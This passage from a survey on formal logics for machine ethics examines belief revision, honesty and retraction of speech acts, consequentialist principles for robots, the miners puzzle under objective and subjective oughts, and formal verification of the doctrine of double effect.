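| Going straight kills exactly one person | Believed | Believed |
| Turning left kills more people than going straight | Neither believed nor disbelieved | Believed |
| Turning left kills fewer people than going straight | Neither believed nor disbelieved | Believed to be false |

Suppose a principle forbids any action that the agent believes will kill more people than an available alternative. The principle forbids neither road before sensing, but it forbids turning left afterwards. If the fork had been empty, sensing would have removed S₀ instead, and the principle would have forbidden going straight.

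One can also prove in advance that sensing is worthwhile. Suppose the car senses first, then turns left if the fork is empty and goes straight if it is not. This plan kills one person in S₀ and nobody in S₁. It kills fewer people than turning left without sensing in S₀, fewer than going straight without sensing in S₁, and never more than either. The proof doesn't require probabilities, but it does require AtFork to remain true after sensing. If the sensor is so slow that the car passes the fork before the reading arrives, the plan is useless.

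A theorem called regression makes such proofs easier. As *Multiagent Only Knowing in Dynamic Systems* explains, it reduces questions about the future, including questions about future beliefs, to questions about the initial state. The successor state axioms do the work, since each replaces a statement about do(a, s) with one about s. "After sensing, will the car believe that turning left kills p?" turns into a question about the start: is p on the left in every initially possible situation that would have given the same reading? (This assumes that nobody is dead yet and that the pedestrians stay where they are.)

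Pagnucco and colleagues add moral principles to Scherl and Levesque's theory. In one consequentialist proposal, only the final outcome counts. A plan must reach a specified goal, the agent must be able to carry it out, and its outcome must be morally no less desirable than the alternatives. The other proposal considers all the sequences of actions that lead to the goal. Duty enters as an addition to both, with dutiful actions taking priority. For example, a car with a duty to look before leaving its lane would have to sense first, whatever it expected to find. (Limarga, Song and colleagues later formalised several further principles in the situation calculus to verify whether a plan is permissible.)

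Pagnucco and colleagues implemented their approach in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy all of a program's rules. The user specifies the initial epistemic state, the precondition and successor state axioms, the goal, and a function that measures how good an outcome is. They applied the approach to a social robot as well as to driving. The goodness function largely determines the system's moral judgments, and the designer supplies it, as with line 5 of the care-robot proof.

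### Having enough possible situations

The car needed S₁ as well as S₀ to represent its ignorance. The number of situations grows quickly with the number of unknown facts, and leaving some out can give the car unfounded beliefs. Suppose the car also doesn't know whether the side road is icy, and the designer supplies only two situations, one with an icy, empty fork and one with a dry, occupied fork. When the car senses pedestrians, it rules out the icy situation and so "knows" that the road is dry, although it has never checked.

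Miller, Morgenstern and Patkos, in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action in an Epistemic Event Calculus*, address this problem in the event calculus, the formalism at the core of DCEC. Their possible worlds are parallel time lines, and a fluent keeps its value along a time line until something happens that could change it. Sensing eliminates the time lines that do not match the reading. An agent that knows nothing about N true-or-false facts needs at least 2^N time lines at the start. Miller and colleagues use an axiom to guarantee that these time lines exist, instead of listing them. Under this axiom, for any time line the agent considers possible and any value it can't rule out, there is another possible time line that initially differs only in having that value.

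Their agents can also lose knowledge. If a robot knows which face of a die is up and then rolls the die, each time line must continue in six ways. This matters for moral reasoning because many actions have uncertain outcomes. A theory with too few continuations would let an agent "know" that a gamble will turn out well.

### False belief and revision

Scherl and Levesque's axiom can remove situations from the set an agent considers possible but cannot add them back. This is harmless as long as the set includes the actual situation, because a correct reading never removes it. But if the car starts out certain that the fork is empty, S₁ is the only situation in its set, and a positive reading leaves the set empty. The car then believes every statement, including that each of its options kills everybody, because an agent believes whatever is true in all the situations it considers possible,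 and an empty set contains no situation in which a statement is false.

Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues avoid this in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* by ranking situations. Each initial situation gets a number, lower for more plausible situations, and its successors inherit that number. The agent believes what holds in the most plausible of the situations it considers possible, so it can be wrong without having ruled out the truth. If S₁ has the number 0 and S₀ has the number 1, the car at first believes that the fork is empty and that turning left will kill nobody. When it senses left, it rules out S₁. S₀ is then the most plausible remaining situation, so the car comes to believe that turning left will kill two people. DCEC's main rule for belief cannot produce this change because it never lets an agent give up a belief.

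Shapiro and colleagues call such a correction a revision, as opposed to an update, in which a belief changes because the world has changed. In their example, a robot believes that the light in the next room is off. It walks in and updates its belief about where it is. Then it senses that the light is on and revises its belief about the light. The robot can tell the two kinds of change apart afterwards, because it believes that it used to think the light was off and that it was mistaken. Judging a past action by what the agent believed at the time requires this kind of record.

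Ranking helps the theory handle false beliefs, but it also makes belief a weaker guide to action. Before it looks, the car believes that the fork is empty, so a principle about believed harm gives it no reason to avoid turning left. The car still considers it possible that two people are there, but finds this less plausible. Because only the order of the numbers matters, the theory cannot express how much less plausible it is. A more cautious principle could forbid turning left if it would be worse than going straight in even one situation the car considers possible, however implausible. That would stop the car from turning left until it had looked.

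One method derives the rankings from rules of the form "if φ, then most plausibly ψ". Klassen and colleagues point out that an agent using this method can lose a belief when it learns that an unrelated one is false. Suppose the car has one rule for expecting the fork to be empty and another for expecting the road to be dry. The method sorts situations into only two levels, those where both expectations hold and all the others. If the car then senses a pedestrian in the fork, it discards the top level and also loses its belief that the road is dry.

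Klassen and colleagues count abnormalities instead. An occupied fork with a dry road has one abnormality and an occupied fork with a wet road has two, so the car still believes the road is dry. Designers can also prioritize abnormalities so that a single serious one outweighs any number of minor ones.

In all these theories the agent can be wrong about the facts but not about how actions work, because the successor state axioms for ordinary fluents hold in every situation it considers possible. These theories can represent a robot that wrongly thinks a drug is harmless only if the designer turns the drug's effect into a fluent that the robot can be mistaken about. Klassen (2021), in *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes*, covers both the starting conditions and the action effects that an agent finds plausible. Fang and Liu, in *Multiagent Knowledge and Belief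 Change in the Situation Calculus*, rank actions as well as situations to handle cases where one agent sees only part of what another does.

### When sources disagree

A robot that gets its information from other machines will sooner or later receive contradictory reports. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, propose an "adjudicator" that forms beliefs about what the other agents believe and assigns a strength to its own conclusion. An agent withholds φ if it believes neither φ nor ¬φ. The strengths are:

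- **Level 1:** at least one other agent believes φ.
- **Level 2:** in addition, it is more reasonable to believe φ than to withhold it.
- **Level 3:** in addition, it is more reasonable to believe φ than to believe ¬φ.
- **Level 4:** every agent believes φ.

Other things being equal, the adjudicator finds one attitude more reasonable than another if it thinks more agents hold it.

In the test scenario, a military squad has intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack on civilians, and must decide whether to destroy the building. The squad applies the doctrine of double effect, which has a clause requiring the action's net good to exceed a threshold. This clause fails if civilians are inside or if nobody inside is planning an attack. The last column shows how strongly the adjudicator believes that the clause fails.

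| Latest report | Does the clause hold? | Strength of "it fails" |
|---|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody | No | 3 |
| A faulty low-altitude drone reports someone both inside and not inside | Withheld | 2 |
| Radar shows two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | Yes | 1 |
| The repaired low-altitude drone sees two civilians with a car engine | No | 3 |

The adjudicator ends at level 3, so destroying the building does not satisfy the doctrine.

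That verdict is right, but the reasons for it are shaky. Two machines report that the clause fails, but they contradict each other, since the high-altitude drone believes the building is empty and the low-altitude drone has seen people in it. The first report is plainly wrong by the end of the story but is still counted, and without it the two sides would be tied at one each. The formal definition of "more reasonable" also has a problem. It requires only that some agent holds the favoured attitude if any agent holds the opposing one. One agent could therefore offset a hundred who disagree, and on a literal reading the strength in the table would never fall below 3.

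Bringsjord and colleagues intend the adjudicator to weigh the arguments behind the reports, not just count the agents who make them. They make this point in reply to the objection that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out any fair way of combining preferences. Their agents submit arguments instead of preferences, and the adjudicator has the final say, much like the "dictator" that the theorem excludes. In the hospital scenario, though, the strengths depend only on who believes what.

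They implemented part of the scenario in their theorem prover, ShadowProver, and left fuller implementations to future work. They also respond to an imagined critic who objects that people must write such a system's knowledge by hand, so that it appears "as if by magic". They plan to connect their reasoners to knowledge graphs, large stores of structured facts, and suggest that automated reasoning could produce new knowledge from what an agent perceives. The calculus can still be applied only after a person or another system has turned the output of a drone or a language model into formulas.

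### Lies, mistakes and retractions

Speech is a good test for the separation of belief from fact, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and whether it misleads depends on the facts. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* keeps the two apart and applies a single set of causal rules to both. From the agent's beliefs the rules yield the consequences it expects, and from the environment they yield the actual ones. An assertion is honest if the speaker believes it and true if the environment agrees, which gives four types:

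| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | Objective truth | Erroneous truth |
| **Dishonest** | Erroneous lie | Objective lie |

The main example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, Falangists interrogate the anarchist Pablo about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. To protect his comrade, Pablo first says that Ramon is in Madrid, an objective lie. When they press him again, he names the cemetery. Ramon happens to be there, so this is an erroneous lie in the framework's terms, and the Falangists kill Ramon.

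The framework gives a killing the value −4 and a lesser harm −3. If Pablo names the cemetery, he expects the Falangists to find nobody and punish him (−3), but they find and kill Ramon (−4). If he had honestly named the family's house, he would have expected Ramon's death (−4), but the Falangists would have found the house empty and punished Pablo (−3).

The moral theories therefore disagree. A strict duty of honesty condemns both lies. A theory based on expected consequences recommends the Madrid lie, because Pablo believes he could escape while the Falangists search there. A theory based on actual consequences permits the Madrid lie but condemns the cemetery lie. A fourth view, modelled on Benjamin Constant's reply to strict honesty, permits both lies. One version permits them because murderers have no right to the truth, and another because honesty would have had worse consequences. If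 the questioner is instead a friend with no murderous character but a private motive to kill Ramon, lying is wrong under the first version and permissible under the second.

The framework stays simple by using a crude notion of belief. It treats anything missing from the agent's belief set as something the agent believes to be false, so ¬Bφ and B¬φ become the same. If a patient's chart leaves the blood group blank, a robot relying on that chart would "believe" that the patient has neither group A nor group O. The framework therefore cannot represent a speaker who asserts something without having a view on whether it is true.

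*Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to two steps to determine what speakers who tell an erroneous truth owe their listeners once they discover the mistake. For example, a client asks a legal assistant how long there is to appeal a decision. The assistant relies on an outdated rule and answers 30 days. The real deadline is 15 days, and the assistant learns this before the second step.

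In this framework, honesty depends on what the speaker believed at the time, so the first answer remains honest. Icard and colleagues prove that a duty to be honest in each utterance therefore never requires a retraction. In the model, speakers can retract only what they no longer believe, so a retraction would be honest too. The assistant can correct the mistake or stay silent without breaking the duty. This is hard to accept as a full account of honesty, and Icard and colleagues add a persistent duty, under which speakers must retract an assertion they no longer believe if they think the listener still finds it credible.

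Consequentialist theories also require the retraction, because the client would otherwise miss the deadline. But if the 15 days are already over when the assistant learns the rule, the harm is unavoidable and these theories permit silence, while the persistent duty still requires a correction. This result depends on what the designer counted as harm. The model includes only the missed deadline, which leaves out the client's interest in knowing what went wrong, for instance in order to complain.

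Icard and colleagues take the assistant's new belief as given and leave deriving it from observations to future work. Shapiro and colleagues' account of revision covers that kind of step. The environment also doesn't change between the two steps, so the model covers an assistant who was wrong about the deadline but not one whose correct answer became wrong when the law changed.

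## Moral principles that judge actions by believed outcomes

An agent that can infer the outcomes of its plans still needs a moral principle to determine which plans are permissible. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines a principle as a function that takes the initial situation s₀ and a set Π of admissible plans, and returns the set of permissible plans. A plan is admissible if the agent can carry it out and it reaches an acceptable goal. The function takes the whole set because, under many principles, whether a plan is permissible depends on the alternatives.

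Five principles are formalised in the situation calculus. In the formulas, goodness(π) is a number that measures how good the state is after plan π, and goodness(∅) measures how good the initial state is. The designer marks some statements as harmful, and state(π) ⊢ φ means that statement φ is true after π.

| Principle | Plan π is permissible if and only if |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | goodness(π) ≥ goodness(π′) for every π′ in Π |
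| Hedonism | goodness(π) > goodness(∅) |
| No new harm | for every φ, if harmful(φ) and state(s₀) ⊬ φ, then state(π) ⊬ φ or every π′ in Π has state(π′) ⊢ φ |
| Remove harm | for every φ, if harmful(φ) and state(s₀) ⊢ φ, then state(π) ⊬ φ or every π′ in Π has state(π′) ⊢ φ |
| Harm avoidance | for every φ, if harmful(φ), then state(π) ⊬ φ or every π′ in Π has state(π′) ⊢ φ |

"Hedonism" here requires only that a plan improve on the starting state, and has nothing to do with pleasure. Under all three harm principles, a harm doesn't count against a plan if it is present after every admissible plan.

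### A burning building

In the running example, a fire starts on the top floor of a building full of employees. A robot can evacuate them, put out the fire or call the fire department, in any order. The employees get hurt unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage grows until the fire is out.

If goodness is the number of uninjured employees, utilitarianism permits the five plans that begin with evacuation. If damage to the building breaks ties, two of these remain. Both evacuate and then put out the fire, and one ends with a call. A third definition of goodness combines a penalty for injuries with a reward for putting out the fire. It permits four plans, two of which put out the fire before evacuating anyone. Limarga and colleagues admit that it is hard to say how much damage is worth an injury.

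Hedonism permits no plan in any of these versions. In the first, nobody is hurt at the start, so no plan can end with more uninjured people. The formula compares a plan with the starting state instead of with what would happen if the robot did nothing, so preventing harm does not count in a plan's favor.

The harm principles don't need numbers, but their verdicts depend on what the designer marks as harmful:

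| Harms | No new harm permits | Remove harm permits | Harm avoidance permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Plans that begin with evacuation | All plans | Plans that begin with evacuation |
| Fire damage | All plans | Plans that begin with putting out the fire | Plans that begin with putting out the fire |
| Both, equally | Plans that begin with evacuation | Plans that begin with putting out the fire | No plan |

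In the last row, the robot can prevent the injuries or the damage but not both. The exception doesn't help because it applies to each harm separately, and each is avoidable on its own, so harm avoidance forbids every plan. A designer could instead forbid a plan only if another plan leads to fewer of the same harms and no new ones. This would permit plans that prevent either harm, but it wouldn't fix the more serious problem that the robot treats an injury and a damaged ceiling as equally bad.

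### Fifteen properties

Limarga and colleagues propose checking a formula against fifteen properties to tell whether it captures the intended principle. They drew the first eight from ethics and adapted the other seven from social choice theory, which studies how to select from a set of options.

| Property | Requirement | Satisfied by |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential equivalence | Plans with the same end state get the same verdict | All five |
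| Maximal welfare | No available plan is better than a permissible one | Utilitarianism |
| Aggregationism | Any plan at least as good as a permissible one is permissible | Utilitarianism, hedonism |
| Independence | A permissible plan stays permissible whatever the alternatives | Hedonism |
| Beneficence | A permissible plan improves on the starting state | Hedonism |
| Positive responsibility | Plans that make the same new facts true get the same verdict | No new harm |
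| Negative responsibility | Plans that keep the same old facts true get the same verdict | Remove harm |
| Harmlessness | If a plan is permissible, so is any plan that has no harms beyond those of the first | The three harm principles |
| Consistency preservation | If there are any plans, at least one is permissible | Utilitarianism |
| Iteration | Applying the principle again to the permissible plans changes nothing | All five |
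| Cut | Removing forbidden plans never makes a permissible plan forbidden | All five |
| Aizerman | Removing forbidden plans never makes a forbidden plan permissible | Utilitarianism, hedonism |
| Chernoff | Removing any plans never makes a remaining permissible plan forbidden | All five |
| Sen | If two sets share a permissible plan, any plan permissible in their overlap is permissible in both | All five |
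| Arrow | If some permissible plan remains after others are removed, no verdict on the remaining plans changes | All five |

Limarga and colleagues treat consequential equivalence, maximal welfare and aggregationism as the distinguishing properties of utilitarianism, but they do not prove that only utilitarianism has all three. A function that never permits any plan also has them, because each property applies only if some plan is permissible. Consistency preservation rules out this function by guaranteeing at least one permissible plan. Maximal welfare implies that this plan is one of the best, and aggregationism implies that all the other best plans are permissible too, so any function with all four properties permits exactly the plans that the utilitarian formula permits.

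The harm principles fail the Aizerman property because removing a forbidden option can make another option permissible. In the burning building, if injuries and damage both count as harm, harm avoidance forbids evacuating first, since the robot could have put out the fire first. Putting out the fire first is also forbidden. If the fire extinguisher is empty, however, every remaining plan leaves the building damaged, so the damage no longer counts against any of them, and the robot may evacuate people.

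### The miners puzzle

None of the five formulas contains a belief operator. They apply to plans with a single known starting point, and Limarga and colleagues leave uncertainty to future work. For utilitarianism, belief can't be added by permitting a plan whenever the agent believes that the plan satisfies the formula. A puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, used in *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010), shows why.

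Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. A rescuer doesn't know which shaft they are in and has enough sandbags to block only one. If she blocks one, all the water goes into the other. If she blocks neither, both shafts half fill, and only the lowest miner drowns. The last column assumes that the two locations are equally likely.

| Action | Saved if in A | Saved if in B | Expected number saved |
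|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuer does not believe any action to be the best. She knows that blocking neither shaft is not the best, because blocking the right one would save one more miner. The belief version of utilitarianism therefore permits none of her options. But Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that she ought to block neither shaft, and doing so also has the highest expected number of survivors unless she is more than 90% sure which shaft the miners are in.

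The puzzle is that a plausible argument leads to the opposite conclusion. With O for "she ought to", it goes:

1. InA → O(block A)
2. InB → O(block B)
3. InA ∨ InB
4. Therefore, O(block A) ∨ O(block B)

Adding a duty to block neither shaft to the three premises in Γ makes the theory inconsistent, assuming that nobody can have incompatible duties.

Kolodny and MacFarlane respond to the puzzle by rejecting modus ponens for the ordinary English "if", though they argue that most everyday uses of modus ponens are still fine. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) also makes modus ponens invalid. In *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, Willer argues that one can solve the puzzle without rejecting modus ponens.

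Giving up modus ponens would be a serious drawback for a theorem prover, since even the short care-robot proof used it. But the → of first-order logic doesn't have to behave like the English "if", so a designer can keep modus ponens and replace the first two premises with K InA → O(block A) and K InB → O(block B). The rescuer knows that the miners are in A or B but doesn't know which, so neither premise applies. Kolodny and MacFarlane consider it a real disadvantage to give up the original conditionals, which come naturally to anyone thinking the problem through, but this matters much less for a robot than for a theory of English.

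### Facts or beliefs

The new premises make the rescuer's duty depend on what she knows. Some philosophers hold instead that she ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, including those she doesn't know.

Kolodny and MacFarlane's main evidence for their view is advice. Suppose an engineer knows that the miners are in A and tells the rescuer, "No, you ought to block A." He seems to disagree with her and to be right. If her duty depended on her own knowledge, he would be wrong, because she had already drawn the correct conclusion from what she knew. One reply is that his advice gives her new evidence and so becomes true when she hears it. They answer that this does not explain the disagreement. The reply also fails if she has good reason to distrust him, since his advice then doesn't change her evidence in a way that would make it true.

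The usual objection to fact-relative duty is that people with limited information cannot use it to decide what to do. G. E. Moore replied that we may be justified in saying that we ought to do something if it is probably the best option. This doesn't justify blocking neither shaft, because the rescuer is certain that it isn't the best option. Kolodny and MacFarlane add the case of a driver who approaches a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably best in light of all the facts, but the driver still shouldn't do it. They agree with Allan Gibbard that fact-relative duties reveal only how the outcomes rank, not how much worse one is than another. If the hazard were a mud puddle instead of a collision, the ranking and the probabilities could be the same, but speeding through might be fine.

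Many philosophers conclude that "ought" has two senses, one for each view. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the rescuer and the engineer would then be talking past each other, and that two senses are not enough. Suppose another adviser doesn't know where the miners are, but can see that a clay wall will collapse and that only blocking A is sure to save nine. He tells the rescuer that she ought to block A. That is the best action given what he knows, but not given what she knows or given all the facts, so his "ought" requires a third sense. Frank Jackson called the result an "annoying profusion of oughts".

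Having many operators causes no problems in a formal system, because each can be labelled with the information it depends on. A robot can act only on its own information, so the principle it follows should be belief-relative. A fact-relative operator is still useful to investigators who want to know afterwards whether better information would have changed the verdict.

A duty that depends on a robot's beliefs can still require it to look for more information, as long as looking counts as one of its options. Otherwise, the duty might seem to excuse a robot that never looks. If the rescuer can phone the mine and learn the miners' location in time, she can save all ten by doing so and then blocking the right shaft. Given the information she already has, this plan is better than the other three, just as sensing first was for the self-driving car.

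### Objective and subjective oughts in stit logic

The philosopher John Horty worked on both kinds of duty in stit logic, the logic of "seeing to it that". Time branches in this logic, and a history is one complete course that events might take. An action available at a moment is the set of histories that remain open if the agent takes it. The formula [α]φ, "agent α sees to it that φ", is true if φ holds in every history that α's action leaves open.

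Horty gives each history a value. One action dominates another if every history of the first is at least as good as every history of the other, but not vice versa. If other agents act at the same moment, Horty compares the actions separately for each combination of the other agents' choices. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that φ if φ is true in every history of every optimal action.

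This definition is fact-relative, and three puzzles by Horty show that adding a knowledge operator is not enough to make it belief-relative. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) describes the puzzles. In each, someone hides a coin, and the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or decline. A correct bet pays €10 and a wrong one pays nothing. The puzzles differ only in the payment for declining.

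| Payment for declining | Objective ought | Subjective ought |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | Bet | No duty to bet or to decline |
| €10 | No duty to bet or to decline | Decline |
| €0 | Bet and win | Bet, but no duty to win |

In the first row, the only optimal action is to bet on the side the coin shows. The agent ought to bet whether that is heads or tails, so it *knows* that it ought to bet, even though it might end up with nothing instead of a guaranteed €5. In the second row, declining is as good as a correct bet and carries no risk, but the agent has no objective duty to decline. In the third, the agent knows that it ought to win but cannot knowingly do so.

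Horty's solution uses action types, which Horty and Pacuit (2017) added to stit logic in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*. "Bet on heads" is the same type whether the coin shows heads or tails. One type dominates another only if it does at least as well at every moment the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, and better at some of them. The agent epistemically ought to bring about whatever every undominated type guarantees at all of those moments. This gives the verdicts in the last column.

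Ramírez Abarca and Broersen get the same verdicts without action types. They compare each action with its counterparts at the moments the agent cannot tell apart, and call the resulting duties subjective. Under two conditions on the agent's knowledge, an agent with a subjective duty can always knowingly fulfil it. This removes the duty to win in the third puzzle. They also argue that action types make it harder to give a finite set of axioms. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) gives sound and complete proof systems for objective and subjective duties separately. It is an open problem whether there is a complete system for both together on the intended models.

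Ramírez Abarca treats the miners case as the first coin puzzle with 9 in place of 5. The rescuer has no subjective duty to block a shaft or to leave both open. Blocking A is the best action if the miners are in A, and blocking B is best if they are in B, so no action dominates either. The verdict would be the same if there were 10,000 miners and blocking neither shaft saved 9,999. Dominance ignores probabilities and the size of the losses, so it cannot rule out a reckless gamble that might turn out slightly better.

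### Adding probabilities

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add a third kind of duty, which depends on the probabilities that the agent assigns. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of the histories it might lead to, each multiplied by its probability. The agent has a belief-based duty to bring about any result that every action with the highest expected value guarantees. If the agent thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, it has a duty to block neither.

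In Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's main example, based on the film *The Verdict*, an anaesthetic is safe only if the patient has an empty stomach. The patient ate an hour before admission, but the chart is wrong. Giving the anaesthetic is worth 1 if the patient has fasted and −1 if not, and withholding it is worth 0. If the anaesthetist is 90% confident that the patient has fasted, the expected value of giving the anaesthetic is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. She objectively ought to withhold it, has no subjective duty either way, and has a belief-based duty to give it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen see this belief-based duty as a good reason to excuse her for the patient's death.

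That conclusion depends on the assumption that a death is only as bad as a smooth start to surgery is good. If her confidence stayed the same but the death had a value below −9, she would have a belief-based duty to withhold the anaesthetic.

The logic also allows the probabilities to depend on the action itself. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use this to construct a variant in which, if the patient has fasted, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1. If the patient has not fasted, both are worth 0. Giving it is never worse than withholding it, so she has a subjective duty to give it. But suppose the probability that the patient has fasted is 10% if she gives the anaesthetic and 90% if she withholds it. The expected values are then 0.2 for giving it and 0.9 for withholding it, so she has a belief-based duty to withhold it. This verdict is bad because her choice cannot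 affect what the patient ate. A designer can prevent it by requiring the probabilities of past events to be the same for every action.

The logic has a sound and complete proof system and is decidable.

### Deontic Action Model Logic

In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) calculates expected values from a model of how each action changes the agent's information. The central operator, O(α|φ), means "the agent ought to do α under condition φ". It is true if φ holds after α and no other available action has a higher expected value.

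The calculation starts from the worlds that the agent considers possible, each with a number for how desirable it is. Every action has a precondition, which here also describes the action's possible outcomes. Simulating the action keeps only the worlds where the precondition is true, and the action's expected value is the average of what remains. For the miners there are six worlds, one for each combination of a shaft and a number of survivors:

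- **Block A** keeps "in A, 10 saved" and "in B, 0 saved", with an average of 5.
- **Block B** keeps "in A, 0 saved" and "in B, 10 saved", with an average of 5.
- **Block neither** keeps "in A, 9 saved" and "in B, 9 saved", with an average of 9.

The rescuer therefore ought to block neither shaft. The averages do not depend on the condition φ, so "she ought to block A under the condition that the miners are in A" is false. In effect, Cignarale solves the puzzle by rejecting its first two premises.

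Because the average gives every world the same weight, the verdict depends on how finely the designer describes the worlds. Cignarale leaves probabilities to future work. If there are ten worlds for different positions in shaft A and one for shaft B, the average for blocking A is 100/11, or about 9.1, and the rescuer ought to block A.

The logic can also express duties about what somebody else knows. In another example, Alice must choose a drug for a patient. The first drug almost always works, but never on patients with a certain allergy, while the second works 40% of the time on anyone. Bethany knows that this patient has the allergy, and Alice doesn't. If allergy and no allergy are weighted equally, Alice ought to give the first drug (an expected value of 50 against 40). If she knows about the allergy, she ought to give the second (40 against 0). Cignarale derives that Bethany ought to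 tell her, under the condition that Alice knows about the allergy and therefore ought to give the second drug. However, telling her and staying silent have the same expected value for Bethany, because the logic averages over both drugs instead of predicting which one Alice will choose. Only the condition rules out staying silent, because it requires Alice to know about the allergy.

Cignarale presents proofs that the system is sound and complete. The method is to rewrite any formula that contains O as an equivalent one without it, using an axiom for each type of condition. But the axiom for negation is not sound as stated:

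O(α|¬φ) ↔ pre(α) ∧ ¬O(α|φ)

Here pre(α) is the precondition of α. Blocking A doesn't have the highest expected value, so by the definition of O the rescuer has no duty to block A under any condition, and O(block A|φ) is false. In a world where the precondition for blocking A is true, the right-hand side is then true, and the axiom yields a duty to block A under the condition ¬φ, although blocking it is not best. Cignarale's argument supports only the left-to-right direction of the axiom. Adding "α has the highest expected value" to the right-hand side repairs the axiom.

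### What quantifiers would require

The stit logics and Deontic Action Model Logic are propositional, so they treat "the miners are in A" as a single unit and cannot express "every miner" or "some patient". Limarga and colleagues use quantifiers but do not represent beliefs.

Adding quantifiers to the logics of duty would raise the same questions about domains, rigid names and decidability as it did for belief, and the extended logics would need new completeness proofs. The position of the quantifier would matter again. When the rescuer leaves both shafts open, she ensures that somebody survives, but if she doesn't know who is lowest in the shaft, there may be no particular miner whose survival she ensures. She would then have a duty to save someone but no duty to save any particular miner.

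With first-order logic, a proof could cover more of the moral reasoning. In the propositional logics, the values are part of the model and cannot appear in formulas. Deontic Action Model Logic has a symbol for "this action has the highest expected value", but a proof has to take that as a premise. With quantifiers and some arithmetic, a proof could derive it from premises about who would drown in each case.

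These oughts have another problem, which quantifiers would not solve. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that many accounts of the miners falsely imply that you ought to rescue all of them. Horty's objective ought has this consequence, because all ten survive in every history of the optimal action. The belief-based ought avoids it but has a worse one. One miner drowns in every history in which both shafts stay open, so the rescuer ought to see to it that one miner drowns. The definition makes everything that the best action guarantees a duty, including side effects that the rescuer would prevent if she could. Distinguishing these side effects from her aims requires a logic that represents her intentions.

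## Verifying the doctrine of double effect

When the rescuer leaves both mine shafts open, one miner drowns, but the rescuer isn't trying to drown anyone. According to the doctrine of double effect, one may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even if causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas. He argued that killing an attacker can be lawful if the defender intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. A standard modern example compares two bomber pilots whose raids will kill the same number of civilians. The doctrine can permit a raid on a military target that foreseeably kills civilians, but not a raid that aims to kill them in order to weaken the enemy's resolve. In 1949 Joseph Mangan gave four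 conditions for acting:

- The action itself is good or at least indifferent.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect does not produce the good one.
- There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose this doctrine partly because many legal systems use it, and partly because people's choices in experiments with moral dilemmas fit it, whatever their ethical views. The experimental support is weaker than it looks, because Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Their view of what the agent intended may therefore depend partly on their moral verdict, whereas a verifier has to establish the intention before it can reach a verdict.

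### The conditions in logic

The formal version assigns a number μ(f, y) to each fluent f at each moment y. Good effects have positive numbers and bad effects negative ones. An action α at time t complies with the doctrine, up to a last moment H, if it meets these conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | What the verifier must establish |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The action is not forbidden | A proof or the absence of one, depending on how one corrects the formula |
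| F2 | The net utility of the effects exceeds a threshold γ | A proof |
| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect | A proof |
| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect | That no proof of such an intention exists |
| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one | Printed as a proof, but in effect the absence of one |
| F5 | The agent would rather not face the choice | Left out of the 2017 formalisation |

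F4 requires a proof that a harm is not a means. But the definition of "means" only specifies when one can prove that a harm *is* a means, so the natural way to check F4 is to try to prove that the harm is a means and fail.

Some conditions require that no proof exists. Nobody can always confirm this, and such conditions also favour agents about whom little is known. If Γ contains nothing about an agent's intentions, nobody can prove from it that the agent has a bad intention, so the agent passes F3b. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Both hit the dog, but only the other car complies with the doctrine. A verifier without access to the cars' intentions cannot use F3b to tell the cars apart.

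The conditions also omit a traditional requirement, stated in the New Catholic Encyclopedia, that an agent who can attain the good effect without the bad one should do so. F1 to F4 assess each action without comparing it with the alternatives. If a trolley could go down an empty track or a track with one person on it, and either choice would save five people, both could pass.

Each condition is a formula of DCEC, but compliance as a whole is not, because its definition refers to what one can prove. A verifier can establish that an action complies, but the logic cannot yet express that one robot knows that another robot's action complies. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord planned to add this capability.

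### From an obligation to an intention

In the trolley examples, a runaway trolley is heading for two people, P₁ and P₂. Let σ describe this situation, and let χ be the formula that neither of them ever dies:

¬∃y Holds(dead(P₁), y) ∧ ¬∃y Holds(dead(P₂), y)

With r for the agent, O for "ought" and I for "intends", the derivation runs as follows:

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K(r, now, σ) | Premise: r knows what situation it is in |
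| 2 | O(r, now, σ, χ) | Premise: in this situation, r ought to ensure χ |
| 3 | B(r, now, O(r, now, σ, χ)) | Premise: r believes that it has this obligation |
| 4 | B(r, now, σ) | From line 1, because agents believe what they know |
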